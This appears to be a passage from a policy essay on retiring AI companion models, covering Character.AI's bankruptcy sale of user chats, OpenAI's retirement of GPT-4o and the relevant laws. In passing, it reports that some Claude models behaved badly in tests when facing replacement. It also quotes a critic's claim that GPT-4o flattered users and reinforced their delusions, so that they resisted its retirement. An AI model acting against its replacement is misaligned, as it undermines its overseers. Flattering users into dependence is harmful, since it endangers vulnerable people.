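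Only one of Anthropic's four reasons concerned users, some of whom value a particular model's character even when newer models are more capable. Another was that researchers can learn from old models. The other two concerned the models themselves. Some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thought models might have interests that matter morally. The interviews follow from these last two reasons and don't help someone who has lost a companion. Preserved weights don't give users access either, but they make it possible to bring a model back. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers, which is much closer to what attached users ask for.

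### Intimate data and the sale of Character.AI

People tell companions things they have told nobody else, so a company that closes or is sold has to decide who gets the record. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Users had talked to Character.AI's characters for weeks or months. The company stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, so the archive was among the things it could sell.

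Two days after the filing, state attorneys general notified the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that this notice reserved their right to object. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that protecting minors was one of their main concerns. In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale on the company's proposed terms. Giella lists them in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

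The attorneys general objected to the sale of data from more than 21 million US Character.AI accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that each chat was linked to a user's profile. The data also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general said that some chats were sexually explicit and that in others, people had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. Yet the company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information". Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the only publicly named bidder had existed for one day when the company picked it.

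In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said in early December that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to the court's approval. The bid works out to about $1.50 per US account, though it also covers the platform itself. The service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

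Leaving out the minors' data deals with the most alarming part of the objection. Minors also lose little continuity, because Character.AI had already barred them from open-ended chat a year earlier. For adults, privacy and continuity conflict. A companion can keep its memory of a user after the sale only if the new owner receives the chats, so a user who wants them deleted will lose that memory too. The fairest solution is to let each adult choose before the transfer whether to move the data, download them or have them erased, with erasure as the default for people who don't reply.

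The main objection to this comes from creditors. An archive with gaps sells for less, which leaves less money for everyone the company owes, possibly including people suing it over harm to their children. But the company had promised not to sell the data, so it is hard to see why creditors should gain if it breaks that promise.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* warns that criminals could copy someone's companion and threaten to torture the copy. Ordinary blackmail using the chat logs seems a more pressing danger, and it would work just as well on people who never cared about the companion.

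### Bonds a company can't sustain

These duties all apply once a bond exists, but a company could also avoid encouraging bonds it is unlikely to be able to sustain. A start-up with 18 months of funding should not market a companion to children as a friend for life. Embodied illustrates the risk, because it did not plan Moxie's shutdown while it could still pay for one.

Developers have some control over how attached users become. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer chatbots produced more attachment without measurably reducing loneliness. A less affectionate companion might therefore spare people some distress when it is changed or retired, without depriving them of much now. The company would probably lose customers, though, because people tend to find warmth engaging at first.

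OpenAI said in its January notice that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It gave these improvements as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. But it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so anyone who had followed its advice and switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again.

A developer can reasonably make a model warm, but if it plans to replace the model every few months, it could keep the personality steady from one model to the next or tell users plainly that the personality will not last. Otherwise, each attempt to console users after one retirement sets them up for the same loss at the next.

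Critics can fairly call such restraint paternalistic. Some people grow fond of vacuum cleaners, so no developer can prevent all bonds, and many users say that their companions help them. A sensible duty would leave people free to become attached but forbid a company to promise permanence, make the companion plead with users to stay, or use attachment to sell subscriptions when it has no plan for closing the service. Developers could check a companion against Do and colleagues' four risk factors before launch as well as before a change.

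### When the model itself may be harmful

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people used it, better replacements existed and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. It did not give safety as a reason, although several lawsuits had by then alleged that GPT-4o encouraged delusions and suicide. If a model does that, the developer's duty to stop hurting people conflicts with its duties to give users notice and keep the model available.

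The argument for retiring a model quickly is that a harmful product shouldn't stay in use while people get used to losing it, just as a carmaker wouldn't give drivers six more months with faulty brakes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, about an earlier API withdrawal, reports a critic named Terre's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, all of which can look like care. Terre also saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

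Protest alone doesn't show that a model has manipulated its users. People also protest when a company discontinues a good product, and most of the #Keep4o posts that Lai analysed expressed no attachment to the model as a companion. If we treat protest as a sign of manipulation and silence as a sign that nobody will miss the model, no reaction could count in its favour. The allegations of harm need evidence from conversations and medical records, whatever the campaigners say.

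The case for a gradual ending is stronger when the people most at risk from the model are also most at risk from losing it. Someone who relies on GPT-4o during a crisis may be in danger if it encourages a delusion, but also if it suddenly disappears. Each extra week of access does some harm and, if people use it to prepare, prevents some. Suppose the first extra week causes two serious crises and prevents five. The company should allow it. By the eighth week, most people who are going to prepare have done so, and that week may still cause two crises while preventing none. The company should retire the model when another week would cause as many crises as it prevents. Nobody knows these numbers for any real model, but the example shows why a good notice period can be longer than a day and much shorter than six months.

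Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for minors over about a month. None of the studies in Do and colleagues' review compares a gradual phase-out with an immediate ban, so it is unclear whether the extra weeks helped or just spread out the distress.

The third option is to let adults decide for themselves. In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI also promised a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults", and many of the protesters wanted that. Adults are allowed to take risks with alcohol and motorcycles, and someone who has found a companion helpful for years knows things about the relationship that OpenAI doesn't.

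Letting users choose is less straightforward when the product affects what they want. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now and also wants to quit. Selling the cigarette respects only the first wish. A dependent user may likewise want GPT-4o tonight and also wish they could do without it. A company could serve both wishes by letting users set their own final date, which they could bring forward but not postpone. Users also need information to choose, and OpenAI's users could hardly weigh the risks of keeping GPT-4o when the company's notice did not mention any.

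OpenAI's position is harder to defend because GPT-4o is due to remain in the API until January 2027, 11 months after it left ChatGPT. It is odd to let other companies keep building products with the model if OpenAI thought it too harmful for ChatGPT, and if it didn't, it could have given ChatGPT's users longer than 15 days. The company could reply that developers add their own safeguards, but its public notices don't require them to do so before using the model for companionship.

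A company can combine these three positions because it doesn't have to treat all users alike. It can immediately close a suspect model to new users, who have no bond to lose, and to minors, who are at greater risk. It can also block the most dangerous kinds of conversation right away, as ChatGPT did when it sent sensitive messages to other models, although some users resented this. It can give existing adult users a few weeks, an honest reason and a final date. But a few weeks is too long if the model is causing deaths and the company can't block the conversations responsible.

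The date must also be believable, or some users will keep trying to undo the change. OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back once, so its users had good reason to think a second campaign might work.

### What the law requires

The new laws on AI companions mostly regulate conversations and include very little about what happens when a companion is retired.

| Rule | Main requirements | When a service changes or ends |
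|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Telling users who might be misled that they are talking to AI; a procedure for suicidal users; safeguards for known minors | Nothing specific |
| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | Regular reminders that the companion is not human; a procedure for suicidal users | Nothing specific |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | Reminders during long sessions; an easy way to leave; safeguards for minors and older people | Advance notice or a public statement, with no minimum period |
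| EU directive on digital content (2019) | A service that matches the contract while it lasts | Notice of changes that make it noticeably worse, and a right to cancel |
| US federal consumer law | No unfair or deceptive practices | No general minimum period of support |

China's draft came closest to requiring providers to handle endings properly, since it covered both withdrawn features and services that fail. But a provider could have complied by giving a day's warning. California and New York understandably concentrated on suicide and children's use of chatbots, which had prompted their laws. *"Death" of a Chatbot* argues that such laws will cause more endings, because companies respond by restricting features or banning groups of users. A legislature that requires protection for minors could easily also require a plan for those who lose access.

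The EU directive fits AI companions fairly well, although it was not written for them. It covers services that charge money and many that collect personal data instead. If a company makes a change that noticeably worsens the service, it must usually tell users reasonably far in advance, and they have 30 days to cancel without charge. The cancellation rule does not apply if the company lets users keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, which gives companies a small incentive to offer old models. However, the right to cancel does little to help someone who is upset that their companion is gone, and the directive does not require companies to keep a service running for any set number of years.

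Yang and colleagues describe the wider situation as a patchwork. The EU's AI Act regulates companions mainly through transparency rules, while Japan relies on voluntary compliance. They found no jurisdiction with a right-to-repair law for companion robots. European data protection law gives people a right to take their personal data elsewhere, but Yang and colleagues consider its technical side underdeveloped. The right also applies more clearly to a user's own messages than to the companion's replies, and it does not cover the model.

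In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a promise about how long a product will work. In 2024 the commission's staff looked at 184 internet-connected products and found that the makers of nearly 89% did not say on their websites how long they would provide software updates. These products were devices, not chatbots, but chatbot companies have the same incentive to avoid making promises they could be held to.

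When a company's privacy policy ruled out selling personal data, US bankruptcy law allows a sale only if it is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to report. The court weighs the costs and benefits to consumers, so the law guards against careless sales but still allows some. No similar official represents users who want the companion to continue. A bankrupt company also can't pay for a farewell period, so a law requiring one would have to make companies set the money aside beforehand, as Yang and colleagues propose for robots.
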